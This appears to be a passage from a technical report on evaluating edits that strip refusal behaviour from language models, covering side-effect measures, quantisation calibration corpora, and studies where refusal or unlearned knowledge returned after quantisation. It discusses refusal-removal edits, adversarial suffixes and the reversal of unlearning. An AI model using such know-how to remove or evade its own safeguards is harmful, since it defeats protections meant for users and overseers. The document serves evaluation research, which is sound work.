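An edit can remove refusal by damaging the model, so the final test should also measure what happened to its other behaviour. Young's search limited side effects with a measure called KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives each possible next token *i* the probability *P*(*i*) and the edited model gives it *Q*(*i*), the divergence is

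*D* = Σ *P*(*i*) log( *P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*) )

It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The search calculated it only for the first token of the reply, averaged over the 100 harmless tuning prompts. This is quick but shows little, because two models can begin a reply with the same word and then write very different things.

For the final test, Young took the original model's full replies to the 350 unseen harmless prompts and calculated how probable each edited model found the same text:

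average of [ log *P*(token) − log *Q*(token) ] over all tokens in the replies

This uses teacher forcing, which suits comparing two models on identical text. The results ranged from 0.004 to 0.279 across the 42 edited models. A value of 0.279 means the edited model gave the original's tokens about 24% less probability on average. That value came from the newer Gemma model with the optimisation-based edit, which also had the lowest residual refusal, 0.6%.

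Young then measured capability with five benchmarks covering knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and programming. Each model's average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Across 56 edited models, including repeat runs and controls, capability had almost no rank correlation with the divergence used in tuning (−0.03, with an interval from −0.29 to +0.24). Capability had a moderate negative correlation with divergence on the unseen replies (−0.48, from −0.66 to −0.24), so models that diverged more from their originals on those replies tended to lose more capability.

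Two versions of one direction-based edit, both applied to the newer Gemma model, show how far the measures can disagree. The second version added a correction for the model's architecture:

| | Standard version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| First-token divergence in tuning | 0.069 | 0.061 |
| Divergence on unseen replies | 0.007 | 0.128 |
| Average capability change | −0.5 points | −21.4 points |
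| Residual refusal | 40.4% | 20.5% |

The corrected version lost 53 points on one of the programming benchmarks but looked slightly safer on the tuning measure. Anyone who looked only at that measure and refusal would have preferred it.

Because the measure on unseen replies uses new prompts and also covers whole replies, Young's results can't show which difference from the tuning measure made it more informative. The search limit also kept first-token divergence low in every chosen model, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. First-token divergence might still separate badly damaged models from intact ones over a wider range. To find out whether new prompts matter by themselves, an evaluator could calculate whole-reply divergence on both the tuning prompts and the unseen ones.

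Refusals of harmless requests are another side effect to count. The unedited models refused between 4.3% and 22.3% of the 350 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. After editing, they refused between 0% and 7.4%, and the rate fell significantly in 41 of the 42 models. The exception was the Gemma edit that had also failed to reduce refusal of harmful requests.

Neither kind of divergence replaces a direct test of the abilities that matter for the claim. In the earlier comparison by Young, changes in scores on a set of school mathematics problems ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. An average over several benchmarks can hide a loss of that size in one of them, so the evaluator should report the edited and unedited models' scores on each benchmark.

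## How calibration data changes a quantised model

Quantisation can change the refusal rate that the final test measured. If the quantiser uses a calibration corpus, the size of that change can depend on the text in the corpus.

### Rounding to a grid

A quantiser stores each weight as one of a small set of allowed values. One of NVIDIA's 4-bit formats allows 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. To fit a model's weights to these values, the quantiser divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, a number that multiplies the allowed values.

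The simplest rule for choosing a block's scale, max scaling, maps the largest weight to the largest grid value, which is 6 here. Suppose a block contains 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 2.4. The scale is 2.4/6 = 0.4, so the lowest values on the scaled grid are 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The weight 0.05 becomes 0, and both 0.12 and 0.20 become 0.2. Without the 2.4, the scale would be 0.2/6, and the three small weights would become 0.05, 0.133 and 0.2.

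A smaller scale would represent the small weights better but cut the 2.4 to a lower value. Which scale is worse depends on how much each weight contributes to the layer's output, and that depends on the input text.

### How a corpus changes the rounding

A layer multiplies each weight *w* by an input *x* and adds up the results. If the quantiser stores *ŵ* instead of *w*, the output changes by *x*(*w* − *ŵ*). A large rounding error has little effect on the output if *x* is nearly always close to zero.

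Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, describe the goal that many compression methods share. For each layer, the method looks for compressed weights *Ŵ* that minimise

‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

where *W* holds the original weights and *X* holds the layer's inputs when the model reads the calibration corpus. If the inputs vary independently around zero, this is equivalent to minimising

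Σ E[*x*²](*w* − *ŵ*)²

where E[*x*²] is the average squared input over the corpus. Suppose a layer has two weights and the quantiser can choose between two grids. Grid A gives rounding errors of 0.1 and 0.3, and grid B gives errors of 0.3 and 0.1.

| E[*x*²] on the corpus | Total with grid A | Total with grid B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.13 | 4 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.37 | A |
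| (1, 4) | 1 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.37 | 1 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.13 | B |

The two grids are equally accurate if every weight counts the same, so the choice between them here depends only on the corpus. A model calibrated on the first corpus and used on text like the second has a total of 0.37, whereas the other grid would give 0.13.

### What each quantiser takes from the corpus

GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence, adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded to cancel some of the error so far. It calculates these adjustments from how the layer's inputs vary together on the calibration data. Suppose two inputs are always equal in that data. If rounding raises the first input's weight by 0.1, lowering the second's by 0.1 cancels the error exactly. On text where the second input is always the negative of the first, the same adjustment would double the error. The quantised weights can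 therefore depend on which inputs tend to occur together in the calibration data, as well as on how large each input is.

AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) uses the calibration corpus to find the inputs with large activations. Before rounding, it multiplies the weights on those inputs by a factor and divides the inputs by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. If the factor is 2 and the grid stays the same, the rounding error in each weight is about as large as before, but the input it multiplies is half as large, so the error changes the output about half as much.

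llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can use an importance matrix, or "imatrix", when quantising a model. This file contains the average squared activation of each input, E[*x*²], measured on a calibration corpus. Bartowski, who publishes quantised models, explains that the matrix affects only the choice of scales, not the storage format. For each group of weights, the program tries several scales and keeps the one with the least error on the weights that the matrix marks as important.

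Some quantisers need no calibration data. Max scaling of weights uses only the weights. LLM.int8() stores most numbers in 8 bits and handles unusually large activations at higher precision as they arise. Both can still change a model's behaviour, but test prompts can't influence how they round the weights.

### Overlap, shared sources and missing inputs

A calibration corpus can cause three problems, and each has a different remedy.

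The leak described earlier, in which test prompts appear in the calibration corpus, keeps the quantised model's score too close to the full-precision model's. Measured residual refusal can therefore be too low or too high. If quantisation raises refusal from 10% to 16% on new prompts but only to 12% on prompts in the corpus, the leak hides four percentage points of refusal. If quantisation lowers refusal, the leak makes the quantised model appear to refuse more than it would on new prompts.

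A few leaked prompts will usually have little influence. Williams and Aletras followed the common practice of sampling 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each, 262,144 tokens in total. A hundred test prompts of 20 tokens would make up less than 1% of that. In the example above, if ordinary text had E[*x*²] = (1, 4) and the test prompts had (4, 1), the prompts would need to make up half the corpus before the quantiser switched from grid B to grid A. But a much smaller share could change the choice between two grids that are almost equally good. Some corpora also consist entirely of safety prompts.

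A calibration corpus can also come from the same source as the test without sharing any text with it. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has separate training and test parts, so someone can calibrate on the training part and report perplexity on the test part. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Because both parts come from Wikipedia, a good result shows mainly that the model can still predict encyclopaedia text.

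Williams and Aletras came close to this arrangement. They used a 2022 copy of Wikipedia as one of five calibration sources and perplexity on the WikiText test set as one of their measures, although their main results come from other tasks. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who measured perplexity on several datasets and found that GPTQ tends to overfit its calibration data.

An evaluator can measure the advantage of a shared source by swapping both the corpus and the test. Suppose quantisation raises perplexity by these amounts:

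| | Tested on WikiText | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on other WikiText articles | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated on other web text | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Calibrating on each corpus gives results that are 0.10 better on that corpus's own kind of text. If WikiText were just easier to preserve, calibrating on either corpus would give better results on WikiText. The same design works for refusal, using two sources of prompts, each of which the evaluator splits into calibration and test halves.

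The third problem arises when the corpus lacks the kind of text on which a behaviour appears. Encyclopaedia articles contain few requests that a model would refuse, and none of the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. An input that is active mainly on such requests has a very low E[*x*²] on the corpus. If E[*x*²] is 0.01 on the corpus but 4 on harmful requests, a rounding error of 0.3 adds only 0.0009 to the total during calibration but 0.36 on harmful requests.

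Inputs missing from the calibration corpus change the quantised model itself, and a fair test will measure that change correctly, whereas leaked prompts bias the score. The evaluator can fill the gap by adding requests in the model's chat format to the corpus, but these should come from a source that the final test doesn't use, or they will bias the score too.

### How much the choice of corpus matters

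Early studies found that the calibration corpus has a small effect on quantisation and a larger one on pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting weights. Williams and Aletras compressed nine models with two quantisers and two pruning methods, using ten samples from each of five text sources. They tested the resulting 1,800 compressed models on general tasks such as common-sense questions.

With GPTQ at 4 bits, average accuracy for the smallest LLaMA model fell from 64.3% to between 63.1% and 63.3%, depending on the source of the calibration data. Quantisation therefore lowered accuracy by about one point, while results for different sources differed by only 0.2 points. Different samples from one source varied by about as much, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3 points. With SparseGPT, a pruning method, a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model scored 52.7% after calibration on news articles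 and 56.3% on filtered web text.

Accuracy on individual tasks can vary much more than the average. When Williams and Aletras pruned the smallest LLaMA model ten times, each with a different sample of the same web corpus, accuracy on one reasoning task ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. That task has relatively few questions, which may explain part of the range, but the result still shows that naming the corpus doesn't fully describe the calibration data.

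Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, tried a wider range of calibration texts, including tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary and text that the model wrote from a blank start, which they call self-calibration. The table shows average accuracy on general tasks for Gemma 2B, which scored 60.7% before compression. AWQ and GPTQ are quantisers, and the other two are pruning methods.

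| Calibration text | AWQ | GPTQ | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web text) | 59.5% | 58.7% | 49.7% | 44.2% |
| WikiText | 59.5% | 58.6% | 48.3% | 44.8% |
| Cosmopedia (written by another model) | 59.8% | 58.5% | 47.7% | 44.5% |
| The model's own text | 59.8% | 59.9% | 50.8% | 45.2% |
| Random tokens | 59.3% | 57.9% | 43.4% | 42.1% |
| Reported spread | 0.6 points | 2.0 points | 7.5 points | 3.2 points |

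Some of the reported spreads differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the rounded averages. Web text and WikiText gave almost the same result with both quantisers, so most of the spread comes from the more unusual calibration texts. Across five models and four methods, calibrating on random tokens gave the lowest accuracy, or tied for the lowest, in 19 of the 20 combinations.

Pruning is probably more sensitive to calibration data than quantisation is because it makes larger errors. Both pruning methods deleted half the weights. Deleting a weight creates an error as large as the weight, whereas rounding it to 4 bits usually changes it only a little. The calibration corpus affects how these errors are distributed, so it has more influence when they are larger.

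Self-calibration needs no outside text, so nobody can accidentally copy test prompts into the corpus. However, the samples that Williams and colleagues print resemble ordinary web pages, such as an article about a rifle and an advertisement for cars. Such text would still lack requests that prompt a refusal.

Both studies measured general ability in unedited models. A 0.2-point difference in average accuracy doesn't limit how much refusal could change, because refusal may depend on inputs that are rare in the corpus and irrelevant to common-sense questions.

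### Fewer bits and more experts

More recently, in *New imatrix dataset*, Bartowski (2026) compared calibration texts for llama.cpp on seven models, mostly from the Qwen family. The choice of text had little predictable effect above roughly 4 bits per weight, but it could affect performance substantially at around 2 bits.

The effect was strongest in mixture-of-experts models. These divide some layers into many parts, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. If the calibration text never activates an expert, the quantiser has no measurements for that expert's weights. Bartowski therefore combined two parts varied text, including code and several languages, with three parts tool-use conversations in the models' chat format. The new dataset brought modest gains over the previous version at some low precisions. The comparison covered next-token predictions, tool use and general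 benchmarks, so it doesn't show how the dataset affects refusal.

Another publisher of quantised models, Unsloth, uses a calibration corpus aimed at coding, chat and multilingual text. To check for overfitting, it compares the first 32 tokens from each quantised copy with those from the bf16 model on 300 examples that are not in the corpus. This guards against testing on calibration text, but many of the examples are also coding tasks or prompts in other languages, so the test gives less information about uses that the corpus doesn't cover well.

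Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, studied a more drastic form of compression. They removed whole experts from the open model gpt-oss-20b and kept those that best reproduced each layer's output on the calibration text. In one comparison, they calibrated on competition mathematics problems (MATH), general web text (C4) or a broad private collection:

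| Calibration text | MathQA (mathematics) | MMLU (academic subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| None, all experts kept | 36.5% | 56.3% |
| MATH | 40.8% | 58.5% |
| C4 | 38.9% | 61.7% |
| Private collection | 40.5% | 61.1% |

Calibrating on mathematics problems gave the best mathematics score, and calibrating on web text gave the best score across academic subjects. This fits the idea that models do better on tests that resemble their calibration data, but the differences are only 2 to 3 points. All three pruned models also scored higher than the original, which is surprising because pruning removes parts of a model. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

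In another experiment, taking calibration and test data from the same source brought no visible advantage. Salim and colleagues calibrated on validation questions from MMLU-ProX, a multilingual benchmark, and tested on MMLU-ProX Lite, from the same benchmark. As they removed more experts, accuracy fell more slowly when they calibrated on English web text than when they used the benchmark's own questions. A shared source may not raise the score, so evaluators should measure its effect.

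### Calibrating on refusals

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned two Llama chat models with Wanda, using either safety data or general data for calibration. For the safety data, they had a Llama 2 chat model answer 420 AdvBench requests and kept the ones it refused, along with its replies. The general data came from Alpaca, with safety-related prompts filtered out.

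They tested the pruned models on the other 100 AdvBench requests, both as written and with an adversarial suffix, which is added text meant to get past refusal. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered without any phrase from a list of refusals:

| Model | Llama 2 7B, plain | Llama 2 7B, with suffix | Llama 3 8B, plain | Llama 3 8B, with suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
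| Pruned with safety data | 17% | 13% | 1% | 4% |
| Pruned with general data | 17% | 24% | 4% | 13% |

The calibration corpus made little difference on plain requests, where the largest gap, 1% against 4%, was only three requests. With a suffix, refusal fell clearly more in the models pruned with general data, as one would expect if that data lacked the relevant inputs.

However, this test has the same weakness as the WikiText example. The safety data and the test requests both came from AdvBench, so some of the advantage may be limited to similar requests. Testing on prompts from another source would help settle this. The phrase list may also have missed refusals that were worded differently, as it did in the studies of scoring rules described earlier.

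Chhabra and Khalili also quantised the models, but they ran AWQ with only one general text corpus, the Pile, and LLM.int8() needs no calibration data. In both quantised versions of each model, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original direction. Pruning changed the direction far more, with similarities between 0.34 and 0.90. However, the similarity was a poor guide to behaviour. In Llama 2, pruning with safety data moved the direction further (similarity 0.35) than pruning with general data (0.54), yet the model pruned with safety data refused more of the requests with suffixes.

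All these models had their refusal training intact. The calibration corpus might have a different effect after an edit, because the edit changes the activations that calibration measures. In an edited model, calibrating on harmful requests might preserve the removal instead of the refusal, since quantisation is meant to reproduce whatever the full-precision model computes. None of the studies described here compared calibration corpora on an edited model and then measured its refusals.

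### When calibration prompts choose the remedy

"Calibration" can also refer to prompts that have no part in the rounding. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the quantiser rounds the activations that a model keeps from earlier text, not the weights. The quantiser computes its scales from those activations while the model runs, so it needs no calibration corpus. The paper uses its calibration prompts, which this report would call tuning prompts, to choose a remedy for lost refusals, such as keeping the most sensitive layers at full precision or giving smaller groups of numbers their own scales.

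The choice depends mainly on one ratio. At the layer where quantisation destroys most refusals, the method measures the share of refusals that turn into compliance, first with one scale for the whole layer and then with a separate scale for each channel (each position in the list of activations):

PCR = 1 − (share lost with separate scales) / (share lost with one scale)

A per-channel reduction (PCR) near 1 means that separate scales prevent nearly all the loss, and the method then usually recommends smaller groups. Selection bias should be fairly small because there are only a few remedies to choose from, but the ratio is imprecise with 20 prompts. In one Gemma model, quantising the critical layer removed 5.4% of refusals, or about one in 20, so the paper recommends 50 prompts when so few refusals are lost.

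The calibration prompts come from the paper's own benchmark, so the tests on outside data matter. The method predicted the right kind of remedy for ten models on 200 AdvBench prompts that it had not used. It also worked on a model from a family not used to develop the method, where the recommended remedy recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals.

This is better evidence than another test on the paper's own benchmark, although success is easier to show for some models than for others. For one Llama model, the remedy reduced the share of refusals lost on AdvBench from 0.8% to 0.2%. The model had refused about 484 requests before quantisation, so the improvement amounts to about three prompts. At a lower precision, the same remedy had made this model lose more refusals.

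### What to record

Readers can check for these problems only if the publisher describes the calibration. In *Missing info*, Green-Sky asks someone who had shared quantised models and an importance matrix which dataset the matrix came from, how many chunks of text it used, and whether the model used to compute it was at full precision. The matrix contains only averages, so readers can't recover the calibration text from it to search for test prompts.

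The model page *Importance matrix (imatrix) for Qwen3.8-27B* gives much more detail about its corpus, a 1.7-megabyte file in which about 55% of the text is coding conversations in chat format and 28% is Italian prose. The matrix used 131,000 tokens, in 256 chunks of about 512 tokens each. At a typical four characters per token, the file would contain over 400,000 tokens, so the calibration probably used only about a third of it. The creators interleaved the different kinds of text so that each chunk contained all of them. Otherwise, the tokens used might have come mostly from whichever kind was first in the file. The Italian prose comes from the creators' own documents, so outsiders can't check it for overlap.

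A useful record covers the following:

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Name and source of each part, with its share of the text |
| Version | Release or date, and a hash of the file |
| Sample | Number and length of the texts, total tokens, random seed, and which part of the file the quantiser read |
| Chat format | Whether the text includes the model's message markers, system prompt and replies |
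| Model that read the corpus | The edited or the original model, and its precision |
| Quantiser | Method, version, and precision of each kind of layer |
| Overlap check | Which prompts were compared with the sample, how, and how many matched |

The record should include the precision of each kind of layer because a label such as "4-bit" can hide large differences between layers. In one of NVIDIA's 4-bit models, for example, many of the experts use 4 bits, but other layers use 8 or 16.

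The record should identify the model that processed the corpus, because an importance matrix describes one particular model. If someone quantises an edited model with a matrix made from the original, the matrix will reflect the activations from before the edit. The effect may be small, but that can't be assumed.

The overlap check should use the text that the quantiser actually read. The searches described earlier for fitting and tuning prompts work here too. Calibration texts are often much longer than prompts, though, so the evaluator should compare each test prompt with short passages from them. If a match turns up after quantisation, the evaluator can delete the passage and quantise the model again, which usually takes far less work than repeating the search for an edit.

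If the publisher hasn't released the calibration corpus, the evaluator can quantise the same edited model with a known corpus that contains no test prompts, and compare the two copies on the final test. Similar refusal rates would suggest that the unknown corpus had little effect on the score. If the rates differ, the cause could be leakage, missing inputs or ordinary variation between samples. Quantising with several samples of the known corpus shows how large that variation is.

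## Testing the quantised model that people will use

Publishers often measure an edit at full precision, but many people run a quantised copy. Perplexity, an AI search company, found in 2025 that the two versions can behave very differently.

### R1 1776

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, refuses to discuss many topics that are politically sensitive in China. Perplexity trained a version of it, R1 1776, to stop refusing. Perplexity's *R1 1776* model page describes a multilingual test of more than 1,000 examples, which the company used to check that the model stayed "uncensored". The page offers the weights in bf16. A smaller version, *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B*, has 70 billion parameters and is based on a Llama model.

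Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined this smaller version with a crawler, a program that searches for topics a model refuses. The crawler starts from a general phrase and repeats three steps:

1. It supplies the first words of the model's chain of thought, so that the model goes on to list topics it avoids.
2. It drops topics that duplicate earlier ones.
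3. It has the model write six requests about each new topic and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused and can start another round.

On Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data are public, the crawler found 83% of the 36 topics that the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model directly found 77%, but the same approach missed the political topics that DeepSeek's model refuses.

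DeepSeek's 70B model refused 12 groups of politically sensitive topics. The 8-bit copy of R1 1776 refused 10 of them, all but protests and subversive content, and the bf16 version refused none of those 10. When Rager and colleagues asked about the 1989 events in Tiananmen Square, the bf16 version reasoned about the question and described the protests, while the 8-bit copy left its chain of thought empty and refused. DeepSeek's model also left its chain of thought empty in 96% of the refusals that Rager and colleagues sampled.

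Perplexity's public service showed similar censorship. One of the company's engineers confirmed that the service ran the quantised model, although the company had evaluated the unquantised one during development. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025. More or better test prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the company would have run them on the unquantised model.

### Ten topics chosen by one of the two models

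The 8-bit model refused all ten topics and the bf16 model refused none, but this result can't be used to estimate the size of the gap. Rager and colleagues found the topics by crawling the 8-bit model and included only those it refused, whereas they didn't select topics by how the bf16 model responded.

Suppose the 8-bit and full-precision copies each refuse 10 of 100 topics, chosen independently at random. A crawl of the 8-bit copy finds the 10 topics that copy refuses. The full-precision copy refuses only about 1 of those 10, even though both copies refuse equally often overall. Crawling the full-precision copy instead would give the opposite result.

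Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap in R1 1776. The ten topics are all political, DeepSeek's model refuses them too, and the public service showed the same pattern. Quantisation therefore very probably brought some censorship back, but measuring how much requires prompts chosen without using either copy's answers. An evaluator could write them from published research on Chinese internet censorship, which Rager and colleagues also consulted, and put every question to both copies. Perplexity's own test set would be suitable only if the company did not use it to guide training.

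The cause is uncertain. In a forum post, *The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, AI safety researcher Samuel Marks offered what he called a reasonable guess. He suggested that Perplexity probably fine-tuned the model in bf16, and that the model learned a way of not refusing that was too brittle to survive rounding errors. One reply proposed that the fine-tuning had moved the weights by less than a rounding step, so rounding undid the change. Another noted that DeepSeek had trained R1 in an 8-bit format, so quantisation might partly restore the model's original behaviour. That explanation fits the 70B model less well, because that model builds on Llama.

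The first two conjectures make different predictions. If rounding undoes the edit, most weights should be identical in the quantised versions of the edited and original models. If the edit is brittle, adding random noise about as large as the rounding errors should also bring the refusals back.

### Forgotten knowledge that returned

More evidence about rounding comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular text while keeping its other abilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, applied six unlearning methods to models that had learned a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then quantised the resulting models. Four of the methods include a constraint that protects other knowledge, and models trained with these kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

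The table shows how those four methods scored on questions about the news articles. A higher score means the model retains more knowledge of the articles. GA (gradient ascent) and NPO (negative preference optimisation) are ways of removing that knowledge, and GDR and KLR are ways of protecting other knowledge.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit rounding | 4-bit rounding | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
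|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA with GDR | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| GA with KLR | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
| NPO with GDR | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 48.9 |
| NPO with KLR | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 | 52.0 | 51.1 |

For comparison, the original model scored 63.9 at full precision and 54.4 at 4 bits. A model trained without the articles scored 33.1 and 36.0. At 4 bits, the unlearned models therefore scored much closer to the original than to the model trained without the articles.

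At 8 bits, scores stayed close to those at full precision, unlike in R1 1776. Scores with AWQ and GPTQ, which use calibration data, differed from those with plain 4-bit rounding by at most 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that calibration data are usually general text, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the calibration text resembled the forgotten articles.

They attribute the recovery to the size of the rounding steps. If the largest weight is 200, their 4-bit grid has steps of 25 and their 8-bit grid has steps of about 1.56. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 10 to 11. On the 4-bit grid, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. On the 8-bit grid, 10 rounds to about 9.4 and 11 to about 10.9, so the change survives.

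Some small changes survive rounding, because a weight already near a rounding boundary can cross it after a tiny move. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 1 moves about 4% of them across a boundary at 4 bits (1/25) and 64% at 8 bits (1/1.56). The quantised edited model is then very similar to the quantised original, but not identical.

Gradient ascent without a constraint destroyed the model, which scored zero even on the knowledge it should have kept. Its score of zero at every precision on the content it was meant to remove is therefore not evidence that the removal withstood quantisation. Zhang and colleagues' own remedy makes larger changes to selected parts of the model. In one test on the novels, it lowered the 4-bit score from 33.7 to 4.8, but a measure of general factual knowledge also fell from 6.0 to zero.

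Later work also finds that knowledge can return after quantisation, but suggests that this is avoidable. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) also found that typical unlearning changes are too small to cross rounding boundaries. Their method trains the model until its outputs on the targeted examples differ from the original's by a minimum margin, and the forgetting then survives at 4 bits. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changes each weight in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by about 0.000001, while a 4-bit step is about 0.00084. Knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, and it proposes a minimum size for each change.

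*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) gives an explanation closer to Marks's guess, that unlearning relies on directions in the weights where a little noise can undo it. *KUDA* (2026) used Zhang and colleagues' quantisation procedure to test a different unlearning method. Its models showed no consistent recovery of the unlearned material at 8 or 4 bits, although 4-bit quantisation reduced their general usefulness. An evaluator therefore can't predict from the number of bits whether an edit will survive. Unlearning results also may not carry over to edits that remove refusal.

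### Refusal at different precisions

Quantisation can also change refusal in models that nobody has edited. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of six models and several formats, including llama.cpp formats whose names begin with Q and a number that roughly gives the bits per weight. The table shows the largest change in refusal for any model in each format, according to a judge model:

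| Format | Quantised copies compared | Largest change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 51.4 points |

Three of these formats use about 4 bits, yet the largest change was 2.7 points in one and more than 50 in the other two. In 7 of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, refusal fell by between 12 and 68 points on the study's direct measure, while a standard measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of its starting value or improved. Comparing refusal directions didn't reveal the losses either, because the cosine similarity to the original direction stayed above 0.97 in every quantised copy that Kadadekar examined. The largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave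 differently.

The effect of a quantiser also depends on the model. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, measured the share of safe answers to 1,067 difficult prompts:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
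| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest of the three quantisers for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. With Llama, it scored above full precision by only about two prompts, although human raters also found no loss of safety (90.8% safe against 90.6%). A safe answer need not be a refusal, so these are not refusal rates. Kharinaev and colleagues also tested a Llama model with the refusal direction removed, but only at full precision. Human raters judged 58.7% of its answers safe. The study therefore shows the separate effects of the edit and quantisation, but not their combined effect.

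Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, tested both together. They gave 313 harmful requests to several models at three precisions, including Qwen3-4B and a published copy with its refusal direction removed:

| Model | bf16 | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, refusal direction removed | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.4% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
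| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |

Refusal rose slightly at 4 bits in all three unedited models shown here. The largest rise, in Qwen3-8B, was about 11 prompts out of 313, and some of it may be chance.

Refusal did not return in the edited model after 4-bit quantisation. Prosvirnin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that quantisation partly restored it, because the share of replies that a separate grader rated harmful fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. That difference is about nine replies, and it could equally mean that the quantised model gave slightly less useful answers. The refusal rates come from phrase matching, which can miss refusals. It found none in a model trained to call a request illegal and then suggest a safe alternative.

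### The four-cell test

Testing only the quantised edit shows how often users of that copy will meet a refusal. To find out how much the edit removed, and whether quantisation reversed part of it, the evaluator also needs the original model at both precisions. This gives four cells, here with invented refusal rates:

| | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 84% |
| Edited model | 10% | 22% |
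| Removal | 80 points | 62 points |

Each removal figure compares two models at the same precision:

removal = (refusal of the original) − (refusal of the edited model)

Quantising both models to 4 bits reduced the edit's effect on the refusal rate by 18 points, because the edited model's refusal rate rose by 12 points and the original's fell by 6.

Comparing the original as its developer released it with the quantised edit that people run mixes the effect of quantisation with the effect of the edit. The difference is 90 − 22 = 68 points, but 6 of those are refusal that the original loses through quantisation alone. When quantisation raises refusal in the original, the same comparison understates the removal.

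The error can be large. In Zhang and colleagues' results for GA with KLR, unlearning lowered the score from 63.9 to 27.1 at full precision (36.8 points), but only from 54.4 to 50.9 at 4 bits (3.5 points). Comparing the full-precision original with the 4-bit unlearned model would give a drop of 13.0 points, nearly four times the drop at 4 bits. For the edited Qwen3-4B, the removal was 70.6 points at bf16 and 72.8 at 4 bits, so quantisation did not reduce it.

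The four cells are comparable only if everything else is the same, including the prompts, system prompt, chat format, reply length and judge. Both models also need the same quantiser with the same settings. This is easy to get wrong with downloaded files, because different people may have quantised the original and edited models. A quantised model may also produce more broken text. In Kharinaev and colleagues' human ratings, gibberish and repeated text rose from 0.7% of Llama's answers at full precision to 6.3% with a 2-bit quantiser.

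Because all four models answer the same prompts, the evaluator can calculate the loss of removal prompt by prompt. Count a refusal as 1 and any other reply as 0, and for each prompt take

(original − edited, at full precision) − (original − edited, at 4 bits)

If the original model refuses a prompt at both precisions and the edited model refuses it only at 4 bits, the value is (1 − 0) − (1 − 1) = 1. The average over all prompts is the loss of removal, 0.18 in the example. Its standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

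This calculation needs more prompts than a single refusal rate does for the same precision, because it combines the uncertainty of four rates. If the four models' replies were independent, 100 prompts would give a standard error of 7.0 points in the example, and a 95% interval around the 18 points from about 4 to 32. With 400 prompts, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would run from about 11 to 25. In practice, the same prompts tend to draw more refusals from all four models, which usually makes the intervals narrower.

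### Adding calibration corpora

If the quantiser uses a calibration corpus, the 4-bit column describes only one corpus. To see whether the choice matters, the evaluator can quantise both the original and the edited model with each of several corpora. Invented results might look like this:

| Version | Original | Edited | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 4-bit, web text | 84% | 22% | 62 points |
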